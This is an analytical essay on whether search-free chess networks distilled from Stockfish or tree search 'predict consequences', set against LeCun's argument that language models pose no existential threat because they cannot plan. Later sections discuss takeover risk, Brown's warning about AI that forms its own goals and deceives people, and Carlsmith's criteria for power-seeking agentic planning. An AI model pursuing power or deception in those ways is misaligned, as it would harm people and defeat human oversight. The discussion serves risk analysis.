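# Does search and simulation during training count as predicting consequences?

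## Game players without search, and the dispute about where their foresight came from

Programs that play chess or Go have traditionally chosen their moves by search. For each candidate move, the program works through the opponent's possible replies and its own answers, then compares the positions where these lines end. Programmers call this tree search because the lines branch out from the current position. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine at the time of *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), works this way and saves time with alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot change the choice.

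Some neural networks now play very well without search. They run a position once through a fixed series of calculations and output a move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a network from the open-source Leela Chess Zero project that has 15 layers and takes in the board as 64 squares. Without search, BT4 won all five games against a human rated above 2100. That rating is well below a grandmaster's, so the match adds little to the Leela team's own finding that BT4 plays at grandmaster level. Another network, CF-240M, handles positions that seem to call for long foresight. In one example from *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), it finds the only move that saves a draw by setting up a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break down.

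Some researchers argue that a machine can pursue a goal dangerously only if it can predict what its actions will lead to, and that today's language models cannot. Game players without search look like a counterexample, since they pursue victory effectively without exploring future positions when they move. The usual objection is that a person or program did that exploring earlier, during training. Whether this earlier work counts as prediction is disputed, and the answer depends partly on what the terms mean, so this section defines them first.

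### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. A policy is a function that maps a situation to an action. It may be a neural network, a program that searches for an hour before each move, or a lookup table, which Zhao (2025) defines in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* as a table for quick retrieval of precomputed values. Calling something a policy therefore doesn't specify how it chooses its actions.

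An action-value is the expected outcome of taking a given action now. In chess it could be the chance of winning after a particular knight move, assuming sensible play from then on. A player with accurate action-values for every legal move only has to pick the move with the highest value.

An environment model is anything a system can use to predict what would follow from an action. The rules of chess are one, because they determine which position each move produces, though not which reply the opponent will choose. *Model-Based RL*, a set of McGill University lecture slides based on the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, distinguishes models that list every possible result with its probability from models that produce one possible result at a time. The second kind is a simulator. For example, a short program can roll twelve dice and add them up, while listing the probability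 of every total takes more work and is easier to get wrong.

A simulator lets a system learn through self-play, by playing against itself or its earlier versions and learning from the results. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, learned from millions of self-play games. It chose its moves in those games using Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines of play and explores the promising ones further.

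### Planning at the moment of action and planning before it

In ordinary speech, planning is something one does before acting and with a particular act in view. The textbook definition is wider. *Model-Based RL* gives it as "any computational process that uses a model to create or improve a policy". Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the same idea as a function:

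f: (m, π) → π′

Here m is a model, π is the policy before planning and π′ is the policy after it. The new policy is better when evaluated in the model, but it may be worse in the world if the model is bad enough. Alver and Precup define a class of models that reverse the true ranking of policies.

This definition doesn't specify when the computation must happen. In decision-time planning, the system chooses an action for the situation it is in. It typically runs the model forward from the present state, estimates the value of each option, acts, and discards the estimates. A chess engine that searches before each move does this. Background planning uses the model to improve a stored set of values, usually for many situations at once and well before any of them arises. When one does arise, the system uses the stored values. In Zhao's glossary, the difference is that background planning does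 not immediately improve the next decision.

A maze exercise in the slides is a simple example of background planning. The maze has 47 squares, and the only reward comes at the exit. A learning program called Dyna-Q keeps a table of action-values and a record of what happened after each step it has taken. Between real steps, it takes imagined ones: it picks a random square it has visited and a random move it has made there, looks up the result in the record, and updates the table as though it had just made that move again. In the textbook's runs, a learner with no imagined steps needed about 25 trips to find a near-best route. With five imagined steps per real step it needed about five trips, and with fifty it needed three. At each square the learner chooses its move by reading the table, apart from an occasional random move to explore, so all the gain comes from planning done beforehand.

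Researchers treat decision-time planning and background planning as competing ways to do the same job. Decision-time planning developed in board games, where a player has time to think, and background planning in tasks such as video games, where the response has to be fast. Alver and Precup compared the two in settings that require fast responses. Decision-time planning did worse in the simplest versions of each, but as well or better in modern versions, partly because it can still improve on the stored policy at the time of use.

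The technical sense of "planning", unlike the everyday one, covers work finished long before the action. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about how a chess network was trained and still disagree about whether it plans.

### A decision with four outcomes

Suppose a player must go Left or Right, after which an opponent chooses between two replies, A and B. The opponent wants the player's payoff to be as low as possible. The payoffs to the player are as follows.

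| Player's move | Payoff after reply A | Payoff after reply B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 9 | 1 |
| Right | 4 | 3 |

The first player uses a small tree search, looking one move and one reply ahead. If she goes Left, the opponent will choose B, so Left is worth min(9, 1) = 1. If she goes Right, the opponent will again choose B, so Right is worth min(4, 3) = 3. She goes Right because 3 is more than 1.

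The second player holds a card on which someone wrote "Left 1, Right 3" last week. He has never seen the payoffs and may not even know that the opponent gets a turn. He picks the larger number and goes Right.

An onlooker who sees only the moves cannot tell the two apart. Both go Right, both meet reply B and both collect 3. The standard measure of a policy's performance cannot separate them either. Alver and Precup define it as the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

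J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and each r is the reward at one step. The formula depends on the policy only through the actions it selects, with no term for the effort of selecting them, so a policy that searches and a policy that reads a card get the same score whenever they act alike. They will act alike as long as the payoffs stay as they were when someone filled in the card.

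What the numbers on the card represent depends on how they were produced. Suppose they came from practice games against an opponent who chose between replies A and B at random, each half the time. Left would then average (9 + 1)/2 = 5 and Right (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5. The second player would go Left, and a competent opponent would reply B and hold him to 1. Now suppose the practice opponent also learned from the results and came to reply B every time. The averages from later games would settle at 1 for Left and 3 for Right, the same numbers that looking ahead produces, although nobody had compared the lines of play.

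Chess has far too many positions to fit on a card, so a neural network takes the card's place. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, until its outputs come close to the desired ones on a large sample of positions. Unlike a card, the trained network also produces outputs for positions outside that sample, and it could carry out something like look-ahead inside its single pass. "Search-free" means only that no explicit search procedure runs outside the network when it chooses a move.

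### The dispute, step by step

The most prominent holder of the sceptical premise is Yann LeCun, a 2018 Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta who now chairs the start-up AMI Labs. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun told an audience on April 1, 2026 that almost none of today's agentic systems, meaning AI systems that take actions in the world, can predict the outcome of what they do. He said they lack a world model, which he defined as a model that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. A system can use such a model to plan. Nam (2026) reported in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* that LeCun said in Seoul on October 12, 2026 that language models also do not reliably predict the consequences of actions.

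LeCun connected planning to danger in a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist and researcher at Google DeepMind. According to a summary in The Decoder, an online publication about AI, LeCun argued that language models pose no existential threat at present because they cannot truly plan. Brown disagreed and warned of systems that develop their own goals and deceive people.

LeCun also said in the April lecture that acting without foreseeing the consequences "might be dangerous". This is consistent with his argument against Brown if the two remarks concern different hazards, even though they seem to conflict. A machine that cannot foresee results may well break things by accident, but it would need to anticipate people's actions to work steadily towards an end they are trying to prevent. The second hazard is the one at issue here.

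LeCun also has reasons for confidence that don't depend on the premise about prediction. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean news report from the same day in Seoul, quotes him calling an AI takeover science fiction. He argued there that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers, that progress comes gradually across many fields, and that present systems mostly repeat what humanity already knows, except in mathematics and software.

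The argument that has grown up around the premise tends to appear in fragments. Put together, it has three steps.

1. An AI system can pursue a goal dangerously only if it can predict the consequences of its actions. Language models cannot do this reliably. They are therefore not dangerous in this way, whatever other faults they have.
2. Search-free game players pursue a goal, winning, against opponents who do their best to stop them, and they explore no future positions when they choose a move. Strong goal pursuit can therefore do without explicit prediction, and a lack of it in language models is no reason for comfort.
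3. The foresight of those players came from their training, in the form of engine evaluations, tree search or simulated games. The network inherited the results. The players are therefore no example of goal pursuit without prediction, and the premise in step 1 survives.

LeCun does not explicitly state the first sentence of step 1, but his inference from "cannot plan" to "no threat" depends on it. Because the sentence is a claim about every possible system, a single exception would refute it, and a chess program could be that exception. A sceptic might still reply that winning at chess is the wrong sort of goal, since the board is small, the rules never change, and the network can only move pieces. That reply is separate from step 3 and would hold even if training had involved no search.

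Step 3 is a reconstruction, but its factual part appears in published papers. The best-known search-free player, from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), learned from action-values that Stockfish had computed. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* describes that work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. Distillation means training a network to reproduce the outputs of a slower or stronger system. *Stop Regressing* (2024), a paper on training methods, cites the same result as a case of amortizing heavy computation, in which developers run the search once, for training, and the network draws on the results at every later move. BT4 also learned from search, since the Leela networks train on self-play with Monte Carlo tree search. The objector adds the conclusion about dangerous AI, which none of these papers draws.

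### What "needs prediction" could mean

The dispute in step 3 is over the phrase "without prediction", not the facts in step 2. The phrase is ambiguous because a prediction might be found in three different places.

On one reading, a system that pursues goals dangerously must predict the results of its options while it is deciding what to do. The first player in the example does this, but the man with the card does not. LeCun's description of a world model, with its imagined action and predicted result, most naturally describes this kind of computation. Whether a neural network does this is a factual question, and the absence of an outside search procedure does not settle it, because the network could be looking ahead within its own calculations.

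The objection in step 3 instead requires that something predicted consequences during the process that produced the system, even if nothing does so now. The card meets this requirement if its author compared the four payoffs. It is less clear whether the card meets it if the numbers are averages from practice games, because a simulator produced consequences in those games but no one predicted them. Anyone who adopts this reading has to say which kinds of history count and how far back they can go.

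The third place is the trained system's weights. "Right 3" is a forecast of a sort, since it says that going Right leads to 3 against good play. A network that outputs action-values likewise makes a prediction each time it runs, however it learned to do so. But the forecast is a single number that doesn't include the opponent's reply or the position that follows, so it falls short of a world model in LeCun's sense, which has to produce the next state. This reading therefore has a weak form, in which a stored estimate of the outcome is enough, and a strong form, in which the weights must contain a usable account of what leads to what. BT4 is a harder case than the card because the part of it that plays without search outputs preferences among moves, with no forecast attached. Researchers have to examine the inside of the network to find out whether its weights hold a prediction in either form.

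## The case that training supplied the foresight: engine labels and tree-search teachers

A network's training is usually easier to understand than its weights. For the best-known search-free players, the developers published the numbers the network was trained to match and the loss function that measured its error, so we can trace the result of a search from the program that computed it into the network's weights. The objection that training supplied the foresight is most convincing when it is limited to what can be traced this way.

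### Look-ahead stored in tables

Programmers stored the results of look-ahead long before they could put them into a neural network. An endgame tablebase is a file with the best move for every chess position in which only a few pieces remain. Its builders start from finished games, such as checkmates, and work backward one move at a time until they have covered every position. Tablebases give the optimal move in all positions with up to six pieces and in some with seven, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Haque (2021) used them as the correct answers when testing Leela on endgames.

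The objection is plainly right about a program with a tablebase, which only looks up the answer, like the player with the card. All the exploring happened when someone built the tablebase, which contains every position the program might need.

A program that can't store a complete file of positions can store some and use them to extend its search. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) described a program that normally looked at least three moves ahead. It scored the positions it reached with a formula that counted pieces and other features, then carried the scores back to the present position, assuming best play by both sides. The program saved the positions that arose in play, each with its carried-back score. If a later search ended at a saved position, the program used the stored score instead of the formula. That score already rested on three moves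 of look-ahead, so a three-move search that reached it had in effect looked six moves ahead. The program saved the new score too, and a later game could add three more moves.

The tape eventually held about 53,000 positions. By then the program played openings very well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel estimated that improving the middle game would take at least twenty times as many positions.

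This led Samuel to a method in which the program compared the formula's score for a position with the score that look-ahead returned, then adjusted the weight of each feature to bring the two closer together. Samuel wrote that a perfect system of this sort would be "the equivalent of always looking ahead to the end of the game". The program still searched whenever it played, but its training is relevant here because it adjusted a quick evaluation to match the look-ahead score without looking ahead.

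### Fifteen billion labels from Stockfish

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, by Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applies the same idea with a large neural network in place of Samuel's formula. The team took ten million games from Lichess, an online chess site, and extracted about 530 million different positions. Stockfish 16 then searched every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds and returned a score in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A standard formula converts the score into a chance of winning:

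win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn converts to a win probability of about 59%, and an advantage of three pawns to about 75%. If Stockfish found a forced checkmate, the team set the label to 100%. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion action-values. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed 8,864 days, or just over 24 years, to compute them.

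The network receives a position and a move. It divides the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bands and gives each band a probability. Training reduces the following loss:

L = −Σ q(z) log P(z | s, a)

Here s is the position, a is the move and z ranges over the bands. P is the network's probability for a band, and q is Stockfish's value, spread slightly across neighbouring bands. The loss is smallest when P equals q. To choose a move, the trained player runs the network once for each legal move, calculates the average win chance from the band probabilities, and plays the move with the highest average.

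During training, the network's only information about what wins comes from Stockfish's values. It plays no games, and its training data omits the results of the ten million games in it. If the network rates a quiet knight move at 80%, it does so because Stockfish searched ahead from similar positions and gave similar moves high values. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a strong oracle, meaning a source of correct or nearly correct answers, and they consider it unlikely that a network trained this way would significantly outperform its oracle.

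Stockfish's labels, however, combine search with accumulated judgment about what good positions look like. In 50 milliseconds the engine reaches positions that are still far from the end of the game, and it scores them with a small neural network. Stockfish's developers trained that network on the estimates of an earlier version of the engine, which relied on human chess heuristics. More search per label also made little difference in one test. When the team gave Stockfish half a second per label instead of 50 milliseconds, a small network trained on the labels solved 83.3% of puzzles, compared with 84.0% before. That network had only 9 million parameters, or adjustable weights, and may have been too small to benefit from the better labels.

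### How much of the teacher the network absorbed

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in blitz, a fast form of chess, when it played only humans. Against other programs it was rated 2299, while its teacher, Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move, was rated 2713. The gap was almost the same in the team's own tournament, at 412 points. Under the usual Elo formula, a player that far behind can expect eight or nine points from 100 games. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles and the teacher solved 99.8%, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was right.

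One critic questioned whether a Lichess rating of 2895 amounts to grandmaster level. A grandmaster needs a rating of 2500 from FIDE, the international chess federation, and the critic guessed that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings for players of equal strength. The critic also noted that Lichess does not pair bots with people automatically, so the network had played only people who chose to challenge a bot. One of the paper's authors replied that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only two of 365 games, and the critic accepted this answer.

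In the published paper, Ruoss and colleagues limit the claim to games against humans and suggest three reasons for the lower rating against bots. People resign lost positions that bots play on, the ratings of the two groups may not be comparable, and bots may be better at punishing tactical mistakes. Strong players who reviewed the games found that in most of the losses to bots, a single tactical blunder decided the game. The Lichess player also had help from Stockfish, but only when a win was already almost certain.

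The gap between the network and its teacher is better evidence of what the network inherited than its grandmaster-level play. The network learned most of the teacher's ability to judge positions and fell short mainly where a concrete sequence of moves refutes a natural-looking move. This is the sort of error to expect from a player that has learned the conclusions of many searches but cannot run a new one.

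### What the labels record

The same engine output can train networks that do quite different things when they play. Ruoss and colleagues compared three such networks, each with 9 million parameters and trained on positions from one million games. The last column below shows each network's strength in Elo points relative to the weakest, from a separate test in which all three learned from 40 million examples.

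| Version | What the network outputs | How the player chooses | Puzzles solved | Strength with equal data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action-value | A win chance for a given move | Takes the move with the highest win chance | 83.3% | +252 |
| State-value | A win chance for a given position | Makes each legal move in turn and takes the one that leaves the opponent worst off | 77.5% | +264 |
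| Move-copying | A probability that a given move is Stockfish's choice | Takes the most probable move | 65.7% | 0 |

The action-value version forecasts an outcome for every option each time it moves, so it predicts in the weak sense of using a stored estimate. The state-value version looks one move ahead with an environment model, using the rules of chess to produce the position after each legal move and then evaluating that position. Only the move-copying version forecasts no outcome, which makes it the clean example of goal pursuit without prediction at the time of action, even though it is the weakest of the three.

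The ranking in the puzzle column reflects a difference in the amount of training data. A position has about thirty legal moves, so the same number of games gives the action-value version about thirty times as many examples as the state-value version. Ruoss and colleagues suspected that this explained the action-value version's lead, and the test with equal data supports them, since the two versions performed equally well.

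The move-copying version remained about 250 points behind even with equal data. Its labels took the most search to produce, because Stockfish had to score every legal move, at 50 milliseconds each, to find the one it preferred. A state-value label took a single 50-millisecond search. But the move-copying label records only the preferred move, not whether the runner-up was nearly as good or lost at once. The team expects that training on the engine's preferences among all the moves would close most of the gap, though they did not test this.

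If that is right, a network learns what the label records, however much search went into producing it. The paper's results on legal moves also fit this. Stockfish values only legal moves, and when the action-value network rated all conceivable moves, the one it rated highest was almost always illegal. The player therefore needs a separate list of legal moves. The move-copying network, whose labels were always legal moves, picked a legal move at least 99.5% of the time.

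### Search as a teacher that improves

ChessBench has a fixed teacher. Other systems train the network and the teacher together, and this method produced the strongest networks for board games. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains why search is combined with a neural network. Search can find a strong move in one position, but the result doesn't carry over to other positions, whereas a network can generalise across them.

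*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) calls its version expert iteration. The expert is a tree search and the apprentice is a neural network. Each round has four steps.

1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a varied set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records which moves it favours.
3. A new apprentice learns to reproduce those preferences.
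4. The new apprentice guides the expert's next searches towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger.

Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect a pair of opposite sides. The first expert was plain Monte Carlo tree search, with 10,000 simulated games per move and no neural network. After learning from 400,000 of its decisions, the apprentice network won 87 of 162 games against it without searching. When they used the apprentice to guide the search, the combination beat plain search in 97% of games. Plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original version.

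Later in training, apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier rounds. A search-free network can thus outplay a program that searches, and expert iteration does not have the fixed ceiling that Ruoss and colleagues expect for engine labels. The objector can point out that those apprentices had learned from later and stronger experts, and that most of the computing time went into the experts' searches. Consulting the network takes little computation because the exploring was already done during training.

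AlphaZero uses the same cycle on a much larger scale. Its network takes a position and gives two outputs: p, a set of preferences among the moves, and v, a forecast of the result. The program starts with random weights and knows only the rules. For every move in its 44 million training games of chess, it ran 800 simulations, each of which followed one line of play from the current position. The simulations favour moves that the network likes, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that the search has tried least. A move that keeps turning out well collects more visits. Silver and colleagues trained the network with this loss:

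l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the forecast v with the game's result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. The middle term is the cross-entropy between π(a), the share of the search's visits that went to move a, and p(a), the network's preference for that move. The last term penalizes large weights.

The middle term trains the network on the outcome of a search. In an invented example, there are three legal moves and the network prefers A. The search begins with A, finds a strong reply to it, and spends most of its remaining simulations on another move, B.

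| Move | Network's preference | Visits out of 800 | Target | Preference after one step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 200 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.30 | 560 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.10 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With natural logarithms, the loss before the update is

−(0.25 log 0.60 + 0.70 log 0.30 + 0.05 log 0.10) ≈ 1.09

The loss is lowest, at 0.75, when the preferences equal the targets. Training raises or lowers the raw score behind each preference in proportion to the target minus the preference, which is −0.35 for A, +0.40 for B and −0.05 for C. If the raw scores change by exactly these amounts, the preferences become 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10, and the loss falls to 0.86. The network now ranks B first, as the search did, but the target doesn't include the reason for that ranking. Perhaps A loses a rook four moves later, but the target reflects this only in A's value of 0.25.

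In practice each training step covers thousands of positions and changes the preferences in any one of them far less. The positions share the same weights, so an update that makes the network less likely to choose A in one position also makes it less likely to choose similar moves in others.

The objection fits the other half of AlphaZero's training less well. The forecast v learns from the results of finished games, not from a search's estimates. Search still influences those results, because both sides chose their moves by searching. The search that trained the network also relied on the network's preferences and forecasts, so each improved the other. At the start, when the weights were random, the only reliable information came from the rules, which determined the positions that moves led to and the results of finished games.

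### Leela's networks

Leela Chess Zero recreates AlphaZero, and its networks learn move preferences from visit counts in the same way. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a recent Leela network, with 191 million parameters, on recorded games instead of running the full cycle. The games dated from April 2024, and an existing network had searched 600 positions for every move in them. Generating such games takes by far the most computation of any part of the usual process, because each position requires hundreds of runs of the network.

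In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues also varied the kind of network that had played the recorded games, and the students reached virtually the same strength either way. They infer that the strength of the searching teacher matters far more than the design of the network inside it. This is some of the best evidence for the objection, because it suggests that the student acquires the quality of the teacher's play after search.

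The new network became stronger than the one that had generated its training games. This seems to be a comparison between the two networks alone, since the games came from the older network with search added. Haque describes a similar practice in earlier Leela training, where networks trained on the game records of other Leela networks became stronger and played in tournaments. A student that surpasses its teacher's network has therefore not been shown to surpass that network with search.

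Leela's networks also compare well with DeepMind's. Soon after the DeepMind work appeared, Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) tested Leela's networks on Lichess puzzles without search, following DeepMind's method. Monroe and colleagues later ran a tournament in which their network earned a rating of 2374, against 2299 for DeepMind's largest. Their network chose by move preference alone, so it ran once per turn, while DeepMind's ran once for each legal move and used more than fifty times as much computation.

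In ChessBench, the version that forecast no outcomes came last. Leela's policy output does not forecast outcomes either, yet it is at least as strong as the best action-value player. The labels may explain the difference. Leela's policy is trained on how strongly the search favored each move, while the ChessBench move-copier was trained only on the top choice. The Hex experiments support this explanation. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the expert's chosen moves and another on its full visit counts. The two predicted the expert's choice about equally well, but the one trained on visit counts was 50 Elo points stronger. The chess systems differ in too many other ways to be sure, but it seems that a network can play well without forecasting outcomes if its teacher's preferences are detailed enough.

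Training does not transfer all of the search's foresight to the network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that a Leela network gets wrong even though the correct move ranks first at some earlier stage of its calculation. When they ran the training search on these positions, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, so the search would have supplied the right training target. But the positions had most likely never come up in training, and the network fell back on a preference for safe moves that usually works well. Other evidence suggests that the network does some looking ahead of its own in such positions, so it may do more than repeat the search's conclusions.

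### Positions that nobody had searched

A common reply to the objection is that the network cannot be repeating stored answers, because almost every game soon reaches a position that never occurred in training. The ChessBench figures support this: 14.7% of positions in the ordinary test set also appeared in the training data, mostly from the first few moves of a game, and the overlap for the puzzles was 1.33%. A network that had only memorised its labels would have failed nearly all the puzzles, but the largest network solved 95.4% of them.

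Ruoss and colleagues also saw something closer to memorising. When trained on positions from only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, improving on the training positions while getting worse at new ones. This did not happen with 100,000 games or more.

So the network generalises, and the comparison with a tablebase fails. But the objection still holds, because the network is generalising the teacher's judgment. Samuel had to tell his program that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He noted that with that one sign reversed, the program would play to lose its pieces, and learning could only make it better at losing them. Likewise, if the DeepMind team had reversed Stockfish's values, the same network would presumably have learned to lose at chess, even in new positions. The ability to generalise comes from the network and its training method, while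 the labels determine which moves it treats as good.

In one game, the 270-million-parameter network disagreed with its teacher, Stockfish. The network's top move was a capture with a rook, and it rated its own side as better, while Stockfish chose a different move and rated the opponent as better. The chess masters who analysed the game agreed with Stockfish, and one move later the network's evaluation matched Stockfish's. The disagreement looks more like a copying error than an independent judgement, though a single game proves little.

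However, if nothing ever analysed the position now on the board, nothing predicted what this move would lead to. Training fitted the system's evaluations to predictions about other positions. An objector who holds that goal pursuit needs prediction must therefore accept that earlier predictions about similar situations, made by something else, are enough. LeCun's requirement is much stricter, since it concerns the consequences of the action at hand. A system could meet the looser requirement and still pursue its goal effectively in situations that no search had explored.

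## The case that only the deployed system matters

Some people argue that only the deployed system matters to danger, because a machine does its harm while it runs. A chess network that beats a player without using search would have played the same moves wherever its weights had come from. People who argue this way can accept every fact about Stockfish's labels and Leela's visit counts, but they deny that those facts bear on danger. Like the objection it answers, this view seldom appears with its premises stated. One reconstruction runs as follows.

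1. A running system affects the world only through its outputs.
2. Those outputs depend on the system's weights, the program around them and the inputs it receives. Training makes a difference only through the weights it leaves behind.
3. Two systems with the same weights and program will therefore behave alike in the same situations, however each came by its weights.
4. Some search-free players pursue a goal effectively against opponents who try to stop them.
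5. Those players would be equally effective if their weights had come from somewhere else. Their origin is therefore beside the point when we ask what they can do.

Premise 2 has a standard form in probability:

P(action | weights, program, input, history) = P(action | weights, program, input)

Once we know a system's weights, program and input, its training history adds no information about how it will act. This is hard to dispute for a network that stops learning before anyone uses it. But the argument takes the weights as given. It doesn't show that anyone could obtain such weights without a great deal of prediction during training, and an objector may be claiming that no one could. Whether that objection matters depends on whether the sceptic meant that dangerous goal pursuit needs prediction while a system is being trained or once it is in use.

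### The premise under each reading

The sceptic argues that language models cannot pursue goals dangerously because doing so requires prediction, which they lack. This follows only if "prediction" means the same thing in both premises. The table gives the result for each place where the prediction might have to occur.

| Where the prediction must be | Is a search-free player a counterexample? | Does the premise clear language models? |
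| --- | --- | --- |
| In the process that chooses the action | Yes, unless the network looks ahead internally | It would if they cannot predict, but the player has undermined the premise |
| Somewhere in the system's history | No | Not if their training contained prediction |
| In the weights, as an estimate of the outcome | Not if it outputs win chances; unsettled if it outputs only preferences | Only if their weights hold no such estimates |
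| In the weights, as a model of what leads to what | Unsettled until someone examines the network | Unsettled for the same reason |

On the first reading, the premise requires prediction at the moment of choice, so an appeal to training can't save it. The sceptic can still reply that winning at chess is the wrong sort of goal, but would need a separate argument for that, because beating a determined opponent also seemed to require prediction.

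The second reading does protect the premise from the chess player counterexample, but only by changing what LeCun must show about language models. To conclude that they are safe on this reading, he would have to show that no prediction went into making them, which is much harder because they learn from text by people who plan. A system that meets the requirement isn't necessarily dangerous, but the premise gives no reason to think it safe.

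If the objector requires earlier predictions about similar situations, Stockfish's searches explain only skill at chess. This requirement is more plausible, but it concerns how far a system's competence extends.

The last reading makes both the objection and the reply inconclusive. A network trained on search results might learn only to choose good moves, and a network trained on data produced without search might still develop a usable model of the game.

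### Lookup tables and borrowed intelligence

Philosophers discussed a similar case long before strong chess networks existed. The Turing test judges a machine by whether its typed conversation passes for a person's. Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could converse sensibly on any subject and still have no intelligence.

Block imagined a large team of programmers listing every conversation that a person could type in an hour and in which at least one party's remarks are all sensible. They store the list in a machine. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the interrogator then types C, the machine finds those that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of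 a toaster" and that the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because there are more possible conversations than particles in the universe. Block roughly estimated 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible.

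If we put Stockfish in the programmers' place, this seems to support the objection, but Block didn't base the verdict on where the list came from. Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because what it does with the list is so elementary. The list's origin matters when we ask whose intelligence we are seeing.

Block also distinguished intelligence from the capacity to give sensible answers. A two-way radio gives sensible answers too, but only if an intelligent person at the other end hears each question. The machine's programmers never hear the questions because they finished their work before the conversation began, and the machine can keep answering without them.

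Block's chess example shows the same difference. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second, and passes each one's moves to the other. Since the two games are identical, he is certain to score one point out of two. But he can't continue if either grandmaster leaves, whereas BT4 can still play after its developers switch off the search used to train it.

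A chess network also differs from Block's machine in that it finds good moves in positions that no search has examined, while the machine makes only puns that its programmers thought of. Block accepted that a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people had made it. He did not say how rich the processing must be, so his argument doesn't settle whether the network is intelligent.

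The machine's lack of intelligence hardly matters to a judgment about danger. If the team had recorded an expert swindler's replies instead of Aunt Bertha's, the machine would be no more intelligent, but its victims would still lose their savings. Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and Psychologism* disputes Block's reasoning and holds that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, but the harm would be the same on either account.

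Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave a system's origin a larger role in *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), an essay about consciousness. GLUT stands for giant lookup table. Even a table for conversations of twenty ten-word remarks, with a vocabulary of 850 words, would need 850²⁰⁰ entries, or about 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵. Yudkowsky imagined a far larger table that reproduces all of a human brain's responses. It would write philosophy papers about consciousness, although its program only looks up entries.

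Yudkowsky asked how such an improbable table could have come about. The obvious answer is that someone computed it from a description of a brain. In that case, the papers it produces come from a conscious process, just as the voice from a mobile phone comes from the caller. If someone instead picked the table out of a bin of random ones, the papers come from whatever process identified the right one. Yudkowsky thinks a table drawn by pure luck would not be conscious.

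The objector can use the same method on a chess network. Almost all possible settings of its weights would play terribly, so a good setting needs an explanation, and for these networks the explanation traces back to search. That is a sound explanation of why the network plays well. But the comparison with a phone fails for the same reason as Block's comparison with a radio. A phone goes silent when the caller hangs up, while a table or a trained network keeps its abilities after whatever produced it is gone.

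### What arguments about danger require

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They engage in agentic planning, which means they use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also have strategic awareness, which means those models represent reasonably well what would follow from gaining power over people.

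Carlsmith places no restriction on the algorithm that does the planning. The system only has to come close enough to choosing actions for their modelled outcomes that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it does. AlphaZero qualifies, but he leaves open whether AlphaStar, which carries out long and flexible strategies in StarCraft, does too. A search-free chess player seems to belong with AlphaStar. Assuming that it plans to win usually predicts its moves well, but fails in some positions where it misses a tactical refutation. These failed predictions count against it by Carlsmith's standard, while the source of its training labels is irrelevant.

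In the report, Carlsmith also warns against assuming that a machine needs an ability for a task because people use it. He thinks such inferences have a poor track record, and cites writing complex code and playing StarCraft as tasks that one might have expected to require high-level planning.

Board-game programs are harmless because they lack his third property, strategic awareness. AlphaGo searches before it moves, but its models cover only the Go board. BT4 is also confined to a board, so adding search would make it better at chess without making it dangerous.

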